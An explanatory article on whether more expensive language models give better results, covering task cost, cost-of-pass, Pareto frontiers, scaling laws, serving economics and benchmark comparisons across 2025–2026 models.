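# Cost and output quality across language models: when paying more buys better results and when it does not

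## What cost, price and quality mean for a language model

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The companies that run the large models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access by the token at widely varying rates. On OpenAI's price list of late September 2026, a million output tokens cost $0.50 from GPT-6 Luna and $50 from GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who pays a hundred times as much presumably expects a better answer. Software that passes hard questions to expensive models is built on the same expectation, as are some proposed contracts and auctions for AI services. Whether the expectation holds depends on what "more expensive" and "better" mean, and people use both terms in several ways.

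### Listed price and serving cost

The *listed price* is the published rate per million tokens, usually with one rate for input (what the buyer sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). On 21 November 2026, OpenAI's price page, *Flagship models*, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same $8 and $40 for the company's top general-access model. OpenAI charges half these standard rates for both of its models if customers can wait for a batch to run, and both companies charge double for a faster mode. Researchers who want a single number per model often add the input and output rates, as *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. The sum is $48 for Astra and $12 for Sol.

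*Serving cost* is what the provider spends on hardware and energy to produce the answer. Providers seldom publish it, and the listed price is a poor guide to it. For instance, OpenAI's fastest tier for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March, though the hardware cost per token seems unlikely to double overnight. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra question adds to the provider's costs but not to the customer's bill.

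### Task cost

What the buyer pays for one attempt at a job is the *task cost*:

task cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose someone sends in a 20,000-token contract and gets back 5,000 tokens of output. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the input costs 16 cents and the output 20 cents, for a total of 36 cents. With GPT-6.2 Sol, the input costs 4 cents and the output 5 cents, for a total of 9 cents. OpenAI charges a separate rate for input that it has recently processed and kept in a cache. If 15,000 of the input tokens came from the cache, at Astra's cached rate of $0.40 per million, the total would fall to just under 25 cents, not counting the fee for storing them.

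Astra's bill is four times Sol's here only because both models used the same number of tokens, which two models rarely do. Output usually includes reasoning tokens, the working that a model generates before its answer, which the buyer often never sees. If Sol needed 32,000 output tokens for the contract, its bill would also be 36 cents, and with any more it would cost more than Astra despite its lower listed price. This happens fairly often and is called price reversal.

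The cost of a task can also vary widely while the model and its rates stay the same. The software developer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) reports what the drawing cost at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons. Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at maximum, more than seven times as much at the same listed rates. Sol's cost 2.41 cents at high effort.

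To compare many models, the testing company Artificial Analysis runs each one through a fixed suite of tasks and divides the total bill by the number of tasks. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found average costs per task from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5. These averages are a better guide than the listed price, but only for a buyer whose work resembles the suite.

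### Quality, and what it is worth to the user

*Quality* here means a score on whatever the evaluator chose to measure. The fifth version of the Intelligence Index, a composite score that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, gives a quarter of its weight to each of knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Its largest coding component depends on whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change. Another component, worth 5%, rewards a model for not making up facts. Someone who never writes code might reasonably want quite different weights.

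The ranking of two models can depend on the scoring method, even on the same tasks. Anthropic reports results on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, in two ways. Scored against a checklist, Claude Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2%. By Elo, a rating built from head-to-head comparisons, Opus 5.5 leads 1800 to 1785. A high score also doesn't show that the work is good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees, though two of them top Epoch's own index of capabilities.

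*Utility* is what the output is worth to the user, less whatever the user gives up to get it. One simple version is

utility = V × p − c − w × t

where V is the value of a correct answer, p the chance of getting one, c the task cost, t the wait in minutes and w what a minute of waiting costs the user. Take a careful model that is right 90% of the time, costs $2.00 and needs 12 minutes, and a quick one that is right 80% of the time, costs $0.20 and needs 2 minutes. If a correct answer is worth $10 and waiting costs nothing, the careful model yields $9.00 − $2.00 = $7.00 and the quick one $8.00 − $0.20 = $7.80. The better answers are worth less. Raise the value of a correct answer to $50 and the careful model wins, $43.00 to $39.80. Now charge 50 cents for each minute of waiting, and the quick model is ahead again, $38.80 to $37.00.

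The terms in the formula depend on how the user pays. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) studies subscribers, who pay nothing extra for each question, so it keeps only V × p minus the penalty for delay. If the result is negative, the subscriber is better off not asking.

Models with similar scores can differ greatly in price. In late September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and cost $0.72 per task against Astra's $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). If one point means one more success in a hundred tasks (a rough reading, since the index is a composite), a success has to be worth more than $254 to justify the extra $2.54 per task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already cannot justify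 the price of Claude Fable 5.2. That model is also slow, taking about 45 minutes and costing $26.54 per task, according to O’Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026), a blog post that relays Artificial Analysis' measurements. The delay matters to someone waiting for the result, but not to someone who leaves the job running overnight.

### Cost-of-pass

When a wrong answer is useless and the user can simply try again, the natural figure is the cost of getting one right answer. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as

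cost-of-pass = c / p

with c the expected cost of one attempt and p the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/p of them on average, and each costs c.

Suppose a small model costs 10 cents per attempt at a hard problem and solves it 5% of the time, while a large model costs 60 cents and solves it 60% of the time. The small model needs twenty attempts on average, or $2.00 per success. The large one needs fewer than two and costs $1.00 per success, so the model with the higher task cost is cheaper per correct answer. On an easy problem, which the small model solves 90% of the time and the large one 99%, the small model is cheaper, at 11 cents per success compared with 61 cents.

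Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a model charges 10 cents per attempt, always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Dividing 10 cents by its 50% accuracy gives 20 cents per success, but half the problems cost 10 cents each and the rest can't be solved at any price. Erol and colleagues avoid this by estimating p separately for each problem, from repeated attempts, before averaging over problems. The cost-of-pass is infinite when p is zero, so they also include the option of hiring a human expert, whose fee caps the cost.

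The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. Running automated tests on code costs almost nothing, but having a person check a legal memo costs more. If each check costs k, the cost per success becomes (c + k) / p. With a $1 check, the hard problem above costs $22.00 per success with the small model and $2.67 with the large one, because every failure now wastes a reader's time as well as tokens. Mahmood's version takes a follow-up question or a complaint as the sign of failure, so it counts errors that the user doesn't notice as successes.

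### Three claims about cost and quality

"More expensive models are better" can mean at least three things:

- The correlation claim: across models, cost and quality tend to rise together.
- The ranking claim: of any two models, the more expensive one has the higher average quality.
- The per-query claim: the more expensive model does better on every single query.

The per-query claim implies the ranking claim, which implies the correlation claim. An example with five invented models shows that none of the reverse implications holds.

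| Model | Average task cost | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | $0.01 | 50 |
| Beech | $0.02 | 60 |
| Cedar | $0.05 | 55 |
| Dogwood | $0.20 | 80 |
| Elm | $1.00 | 75 |

The correlation claim holds because the two most expensive models get 75 and 80 queries right, while the other three get between 50 and 60. The ranking claim fails twice, because Cedar does worse than the cheaper Beech and Elm does worse than the cheaper Dogwood.

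The per-query claim can fail even when the more expensive model is far better on average. Suppose that, out of 100 queries, Ash and Dogwood both answer the same 45 correctly, Dogwood alone gets another 35, Ash alone gets 5, and both miss the remaining 15. Dogwood answers 80 correctly and Ash 50, yet on five queries a user would pay twenty cents for a wrong answer from Dogwood when Ash would have given the right one for one cent.

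In economics, one option *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. Beech dominates Cedar, and Dogwood dominates Elm, so a buyer who cares only about cost and average quality has no reason to choose Cedar or Elm. The models that no other model dominates (Ash, Beech and Dogwood) form the *Pareto frontier*.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same listed price and tied on the Intelligence Index, but Astra cost only about 40% as much per task (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Astra therefore dominated Fable 5.1 on index score and cost per task. By 17 November, most of the models on the frontier for cost per task were OpenAI's, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The highest-scoring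 model is on the frontier whatever it costs, because no other model matches its quality, so a place on the frontier is not always a sign of good value.

### Measuring the correlation

The three common measures of correlation all range from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points lie to a rising straight line. For the five invented models it is 0.62. It is this low largely because Elm costs a dollar, far more than the others, but scores below Dogwood. Using the logarithm of cost, so that each doubling counts as an equal step, raises the coefficient to 0.85. A Pearson figure for models whose prices differ a hundredfold therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale the analyst used. Spearman's coefficient, which is 0.8 here, avoids the problem by replacing each cost and each score with its rank before computing Pearson's coefficient.

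Kendall's tau works with pairs, which makes it the easiest to turn into advice for a buyer. Take every pair of models and ask whether the more expensive one also scores higher. If there are N pairs and D of them are in the wrong order, then without ties the other N − D are in the right order, and tau is the difference between the two counts as a share of all pairs:

tau = ((N − D) − D) / N = 1 − 2D/N

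Rearranging gives the share of wrongly ordered pairs as D/N = (1 − tau)/2. The five models make ten pairs, two of them wrongly ordered, so tau is 0.6 and the share is 0.2. A buyer who always picks the more expensive model in a pair therefore gets the better one in four pairs out of five. At a tau of zero, the buyer would do no better than chance.

Chen and colleagues made a different comparison, between listed price and task cost, that can be used to check the arithmetic. Their average tau of 0.563 implies that just under 22% of pairs are out of order, and their direct count is 55 out of 252, or 21.8%. The arithmetic doesn't hold exactly when there are ties, which are common when testers round scores to whole points.

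Without ties, a pair is wrongly ordered exactly when the cheaper model is also better. A Pareto frontier contains no such pairs, so tau is always 1 among the models on it, and tau can be low across a whole market even when price perfectly orders the models worth buying. Tau also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. Choosing Cedar over Beech wastes three cents a query and choosing Elm over Dogwood wastes eighty, but each counts as one wrongly ordered pair.

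## Why larger models usually perform better and cost more to run

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Adding parameters usually makes a model's predictions more accurate, but it also increases the computation needed for each token. This is the main reason to expect better answers from a model that costs more to run. However, neither accuracy nor computation increases with size in a perfectly regular way.

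### Why more parameters reduce prediction error

In the main stage of training, a model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. Its *loss*, which is lower when its predictions are better, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

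One explanation for why larger models perform better is that they have more room to keep concepts separate. A model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space, and the model's width is the number of dimensions in that space. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a model has to fit more than fifty thousand tokens, and even more concepts, into a few thousand dimensions at most. The directions therefore overlap, and a signal for one concept leaks into others. Wider models have less overlap. When there are many more directions than dimensions, the squared overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/width, and the loss shrank at the same rate in a toy model that learned to compress and recover lists of features.

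Four families of open models roughly fit this pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a fitted exponent of 0.91, where the theory predicts 1. It also notes that the evidence comes from the part of the model that produces the final output, so the result doesn't show that overlap drives the loss throughout the network.

Depth seems to help for a different reason. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that successive layers make similar small corrections whose errors partly average out, so the error due to limited depth falls as 1/depth. A model has roughly 12 × width² × depth parameters. Doubling both width and depth takes eight times as many parameters and halves the part of the loss that comes from limited size. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis, though it is close to what earlier researchers found by experiment.

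### The scaling law of 2022

The best-known of those experiments is by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data.

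Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got different constants, partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
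| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

A model of 7 billion parameters and one of 70 billion, both trained on the same data, have the same E and B/D^β, so they differ only in A/N^α. With the 2022 constants, this term falls from 0.186 for the smaller model to 0.085 for the larger, a drop of 0.101. With the newer constants, it falls from 0.182 to 0.081, a drop of 0.100. The two fits give nearly the same drop because they differ mainly in E and in the effect of data, which cancel out when one model's loss is subtracted from the other's.

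A drop of 0.10 means that the larger model assigns the correct next token about 10% more probability, on geometric average. The next tenfold increase, to 700 billion parameters, would lower the loss by about another 0.045. Both figures are extrapolations beyond the model sizes in the experiment, and the second extends far beyond them.

The formula also implies that extra parameters bring the same gain however much data the model sees, which isn't quite right. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined hundreds of training runs and found that size and data reinforce each other. They raise the two penalties, added together, to a power k:

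L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

In the team's own runs, changing the formula cut the average error in predicting the largest runs from 5.17% to 0.70%. In another team's runs, it cut the error only from 2.46% to 2.31%. The original formula works well when model size and the amount of data are roughly in balance, and works worst when one is far too large for the other.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The re-estimated formula gives losses of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher.

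Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the best ratio for a fixed training budget. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they do so to get a small model that is cheap to run. Parameter counts alone are therefore of little use for comparing models with very different amounts of training.

### From lower loss to higher scores

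Buyers care about how well a model performs tasks rather than about its loss. On many benchmarks, the score follows an S-shaped curve as the loss falls. It barely changes at first, then climbs quickly, then levels off near the top. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fits such a curve to MMLU scores, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a separate curve for each benchmark.

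The same drop in loss can raise scores by very different amounts on different tests. Suppose it triples the odds of a correct answer on each of three hypothetical tests. The score rises from 2% to 6% on the hard test, from 50% to 75% on the medium one, and from 95% to 98% on the easy one. A buyer who tried a small and a large model on the easy test might reasonably conclude that they were equally good.

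A small gain in accuracy per step can matter more on long tasks. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* treats a task of several steps as successful only if every step succeeds. With 20 independent steps, a model that gets 95% of steps right completes 36% of tasks, while one that gets 98% right completes 67%. In practice, models can often correct their mistakes, so the real difference is probably smaller.

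Returns diminish because the loss falls more and more slowly as scale increases. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris et al., 2023) notes that cutting an error rate from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data or computation.

Accuracy is fairly predictable when averaged over many tasks, but less so on single tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that average accuracy on five benchmarks follows a single curve against loss, regardless of model size. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18.

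Larger models help on more than 18 of the 46 tasks. The other 28 include tasks where scores jump suddenly or rise noisily, tasks with no trend, and tasks where better-trained models do worse. Forecasts fail on most of these 28 tasks, but only some of them show no improvement.

### Comparing sizes within one family

Models from different companies differ in much more than size. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume in *LLMRouterBench* that larger models typically do better. But among the 20 models of about 7 billion parameters that they tested, different models led in mathematics and in code, which size can't explain. To isolate the effect of size, researchers train several sizes of one model in the same way.

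Lourie and colleagues analyse one such family, which Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025. It has five sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and the developers trained them on several different collections of text. The results varied by task:

- On MMLU, scores rose as the loss fell, though with some noise.
- On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, they rose smoothly.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they showed no clear trend.

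Lourie and colleagues attribute the BoolQ result to the narrow range of losses in the family, because a trend appears in an older set of models with a wider range. But CommonsenseQA scores go up and down in that older set. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices, so even a controlled comparison depends on how the testers ask the questions. All of these models are much smaller than commercial models.

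*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that, with only 200 million training tokens, extra parameters did little for models trained in the standard way. With stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting the quirks of a small dataset, average accuracy rose steadily with size, though with diminishing returns.

Lower loss does not always make a model more useful. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) compares models of seven sizes trained on the same data. The larger models always had lower loss, but on some tasks they did no better. This may not apply to general models, because chemical notation is not ordinary text. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models with identical loss differed substantially in task performance.

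### Why size raises the cost of each token

To produce a token, the hardware multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. That is about two operations per parameter, or about 14 billion per token for a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion for one with 70 billion.

The chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) analyzes Nvidia's H100 chip at a rent of $2 an hour. At its peak, the chip performs about a million billion operations per second and reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. Reading it once uses 42 milliseconds of chip time, while the arithmetic for one token uses 0.14 milliseconds. An H100 holds only 80 gigabytes, so this model needs at least two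 chips, while the 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one.

Providers avoid most of the waste by *batching*, which means producing tokens for many requests at once. One read of the parameters then serves the whole batch. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, the chip time per token is the larger of two quantities:

reading time = size of the model in bytes / (requests in the batch × memory speed)

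arithmetic time = 2 × parameters / arithmetic speed

With the H100's peak figures, a million output tokens would cost:

| Requests in the batch | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.36 | $23.57 |
| 10 | $0.24 | $2.36 |
| 100 | $0.024 | $0.24 |
| 303 or more | $0.008 | $0.08 |

At the same batch size, the larger model costs ten times as much per token as the small one. But when it handles 100 requests at a time, it costs only a tenth as much per token as the small model handling one request. A large model with many users can therefore be cheaper per token to serve than a small model with few. Beyond about 303 requests, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and larger batches don't reduce the cost per token any further.

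Real costs are higher, since chips fall short of their peak speeds and lose time exchanging data with one another. Erdil's full cost model accounts for this and assumes that customers will pay extra for speed. It gives $0.27 per million tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B and $1.31 for Llama 3.1 405B, both at one byte per parameter. The 405B model is 5.8 times as large and costs 4.9 times as much per token.

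Larger models are also slower. As a rule of thumb, Erdil finds that a model's top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. If Llama 3 8B runs at 400 tokens per second, the rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one, close to the speeds leading hosts achieved in 2024.

### Long inputs

As *SnowballCost* (2026) explains, the requests in a batch share one read of the parameters, but each needs its own cache of intermediate results for all its earlier tokens. The chips have to read each cache again for every new token in that request, so batching doesn't reduce this work.

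With long inputs, the cache can cost more than the parameters do. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. With 100,000 tokens of text to refer back to, each new token requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache. That alone costs about $6.06 per million output tokens, whatever the batch size. DeepSeek-V3 has more than five times as many parameters, but its cache is about a sixth as large per token, and Erdil estimates that it is roughly six times cheaper on inputs of this length when speed isn't a priority.

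### Mixture-of-experts models

In a *dense* model, every token uses every parameter. A *mixture-of-experts* model splits much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts, so only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. At two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 74 billion operations, roughly half as many as in a dense model with 70 billion parameters.

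Memory is a different matter. The provider has to keep all 671 billion parameters loaded, which takes many chips. And the tokens in a batch choose different experts. If they chose at random, the share of experts that the chips have to read at each step would be

1 − (1 − 8/256)^b

where b is the number of requests in the batch. The share is 3% for one request, 64% for 32 and 96% for 100. With 100 requests, the chips read nearly the whole model, but each expert serves only about three tokens on average. In a dense model, every parameter they read serves all 100. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs much larger batches to spread the cost of reading.

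The routing of tokens to experts isn't entirely random, which makes the cost even harder to predict. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) points out that two batches of the same size, with the same number of active parameters per token, can require reading different numbers of weights from memory, depending on how many experts their tokens share.

Whether the design saves money depends on which models are compared. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens, compared with $1.31 for the dense Llama 3.1 405B, and runs nearly twice as fast, even though it has more parameters in total.

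In *The qs Inequality*, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026) compare a mixture-of-experts model with a hypothetical dense model of equal quality. They estimate that on the same 64 chips the dense model would produce 2.1 times as many tokens per second with 1,000 tokens of context, 5.3 times as many with 16,000 and 4.5 times as many with 128,000. In their view, a mixture of experts mainly saves money in training.

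These are calculations, not measurements, and they depend heavily on how large the dense model would have to be. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena assume five times the active parameters, based on experiments with older and much smaller models. If the dense model had to be larger, its advantage would shrink.

### Price as a stand-in for size

Leading laboratories seldom disclose how large their models are, so people often treat a high price as a sign of a large model. Even for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Erdil had to rely on an outside report of its design.

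Price is an unreliable sign of a model's size, even when it closely follows the serving cost. Providers can store each parameter with less precision, which saves memory at some risk to quality. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens at 16 bits per parameter, $0.37 at 8 bits and $0.23 at 4 bits, a threefold range for the same number of parameters.

Price also depends on the provider's markup. Any company with enough chips can host an open model like Llama 3, so competition between hosts holds prices down. In 2024, the hosts Erdil looked at seemed to charge less than twice what the chips cost to rent. One of them, Fireworks, charged 20 cents per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version and 90 cents for the 70-billion-parameter version, which is 4.5 times the price for almost nine times the parameters. Closed models don't face this competition between hosts,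 and outsiders usually don't know their size or markup.

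## How closely price tracks quality across models

Across the market, more expensive models tend to score higher, but there are many exceptions, and the relation largely disappears among expensive models. The evidence comes from several groups that ran many models on the same tasks in 2025 and 2026. They disagree about how strong the relation is, partly because they measured different things.

### Across the whole range of prices

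In September and October 2026, *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested how much 20 models know. Each model had to list every fact it knew about each of 500 subjects of Wikipedia articles. Another model checked the lists against Wikipedia and other web pages. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed facts that the sources support) with recall (the share of the sources' facts that the model listed). Scores ranged from 0.093 for Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, to 0.452 for Gemini 3 Flash.

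The Pearson correlation between F1 and the logarithm of the listed output price was 0.69, so price accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores (0.69² = 0.48). A standard formula can estimate how often the more expensive of two models is the better one, which is more useful for a buyer to know.

Suppose that log price and F1 follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means roughly that both are bell-shaped and that a straight line relates them. Pick two models at random. The gap between their log prices and the gap between their scores then have the same correlation, r, as price and score themselves. The probability that the two gaps have the same sign is

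1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.69, arcsin(r) is 0.761 radians, so the probability is 0.5 + 0.761/3.142 = 0.742.

The more expensive model should therefore have the higher score in about 74% of pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.48. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the cheaper model should score higher in about 49 of them, or one in four. Starting from the Spearman correlation of 0.71 gives 76% instead.

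With only twenty models, the usual 95% confidence interval for r runs from 0.36 to 0.87, so the share of correctly ordered pairs could be from 62% to 83%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several of the models come from the same companies and aren't independent.

The average also hides how much depends on the size of the price gap. Under the same assumptions, if two log prices differ by d standard deviations, the more expensive model has the higher score with probability

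Φ(r × d / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that one standard deviation is a factor of four in price. A model that costs twice as much as another then does better 63% of the time, one that costs four times as much does better 75% of the time, and one that costs sixteen times as much does better 91% of the time. A small price difference says little about which model is better, while a very large one is fairly reliable.

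Even a much more expensive model can score lower, however. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.340 at $0.42 per million output tokens, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.213 at $5.00, twelve times the price. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.390, lower than Google's cheaper Flash model. Among the ten models with openly available weights, size predicted F1 better than price did, with correlations of 0.81 for the logarithm of parameter count and 0.67 for the logarithm of price. With only ten models, that difference could be due to chance. Among the ten closed models, the correlation between F1 and price was 0.60, which is not statistically significant.

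An older and larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025), shows how much models at the same price can differ. It gave 97 models 899 multiple-choice questions from Chilean exams for teachers. By June 2025, scores ranged from 28% to 89%, and listed input prices ranged from one cent to nearly $100 per million tokens. The cheapest model scored lowest, but a cheaper model outscored the most expensive one.

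Near any given price, the best and worst models scored about 20 percentage points apart. That gap is well beyond the margin of error, which is about three points with 899 questions, and scores barely changed when the team ran eight of the models 20 times each. A buyer who chose at random among models at a given price could easily have ended up with a worse one than was available for a tenth of the price.

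### Near the top of the market

In the studies above, much of the relation between price and quality comes from very cheap models. Among the strongest models, the results are much less favourable to the expensive ones.

*Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (Fu, Karri and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in February and March 2026 on 202 tasks in Verilog, a language chip designers use to describe circuits. Each model made five attempts at each task. A design scored zero if it contained syntax errors, could not be turned into logic gates or failed its tests. Otherwise, it scored up to 100 depending on how its chip area, speed and number of warnings compared with those of an expert's design.

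These are the five models with the highest best-of-five scores, in order of cost:

| Model | Cost per task | Best of five attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | $0.002 | 81.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $0.005 | 80.8 | 75.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | $0.01 | 85.1 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | $0.12 | 81.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5-Pro | $0.26 | 80.5 | 72.3 |

GPT-5-Pro cost 26 times as much as Gemini-3-Pro and had lower single-attempt and best-of-five scores. The more expensive model scored lower in six of the table's ten pairs by best-of-five score, and in four by single-attempt score. Which score matters depends on the buyer. Someone who can test designs automatically could run Gemini-3-Flash five times for a cent and keep the best result, which would score 81.2 on average, whereas one call to GPT-5-Pro costs 26 cents and scores 72.3.

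Fu and colleagues conclude that cost and quality correlate poorly, but they don't give a coefficient. The five models above aren't enough to estimate one because their scores are all very high and too similar. Cost and quality would probably look more closely related across all 32 models, because the two lowest scores belong to small, cheap models, Mistral-Nemo (18.1) and GPT-5-Nano (35.0).

The Intelligence Index shows the same pattern among more recent models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 scored two to three points below Claude Opus 4.8 in June but would cost more per task once Anthropic's promotional pricing ended. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 cost 26% less per task. The two models were further apart on AA-Briefcase, the test of office work, where Artificial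 Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1720 at $17.79 per task for Opus 5 and 1574 at $22.30 for Fable 5. With a 146-point lead, Opus 5 should win about 70% of head-to-head comparisons while costing a fifth less.

By September, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.3 of the index, with these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
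| Claude Opus 5 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 42 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 |

Astra tied for the top score but cost much less per task. Artificial Analysis found another tie on a separate index of coding agents, where Astra cost about 60% as much as Fable 5.1. But paying more sometimes did buy a better model. Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.5 times the listed price.

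Any ranking of models by value for money goes out of date within weeks. The number of companies on the frontier for score and cost per task fell from four in September to three by mid-November. The top of the index changes just as quickly, and in late October Artificial Analysis named Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the new leader on version 5.

### How the answer depends on the task

Cost and quality can be strongly related on one set of tasks and unrelated on another, even with the same models and the same way of measuring cost. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models write programs in seven programming languages, in an experiment that ended on 4 November 2026. One set of tasks was 10 programs that need a lot of computation, and the other was 99 short problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website.

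Rua and colleagues measured quality by the speed of the code. They timed only correct programs, and compared two models only on problems that both had solved in the same language. On the heavy programs, models that cost more per attempt wrote faster code, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. Most of this correlation came from the four cheapest models, three of which wrote the slowest code. Without those four, the correlation fell to 0.53 and was no longer significant. On the LeetCode problems, cost and speed had no significant relation.

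The three models that cost the most per correct solution wrote slower code than GPT-6 Astra. Their programs took 19% to 61% longer to run than Astra's on the LeetCode problems and 21% to 29% longer on the heavy ones. A correct LeetCode solution cost 1.1 cents from Astra and 2.9 cents from Claude Fable 5.1, and a correct heavy program cost 3.9 cents from Astra and 20 cents from Fable 5.1.

Rua and colleagues publish prices and success rates, so we can also check whether more expensive models write working code more often. Among the 75 pairs of models with different listed output prices, leaving out ties in success rate, the more expensive model had the higher success rate in 53 of 74 pairs on the LeetCode problems (72%) and 55 of 72 on the heavy programs (76%). These shares are close to the 74% from *Beyond Questions*, which used a different kind of task. Astra is listed at $25 per million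 output tokens, half of what OpenAI charged in September. At the September price, each count would rise by two.

Some tasks are so easy that a more expensive model does no better. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight simple tasks that economists use in experiments to measure how hard people work. Every model got every addition problem right, and average scores were at least 90% on three other tasks. At the other extreme, the models solved only a quarter of the sudokus on average.

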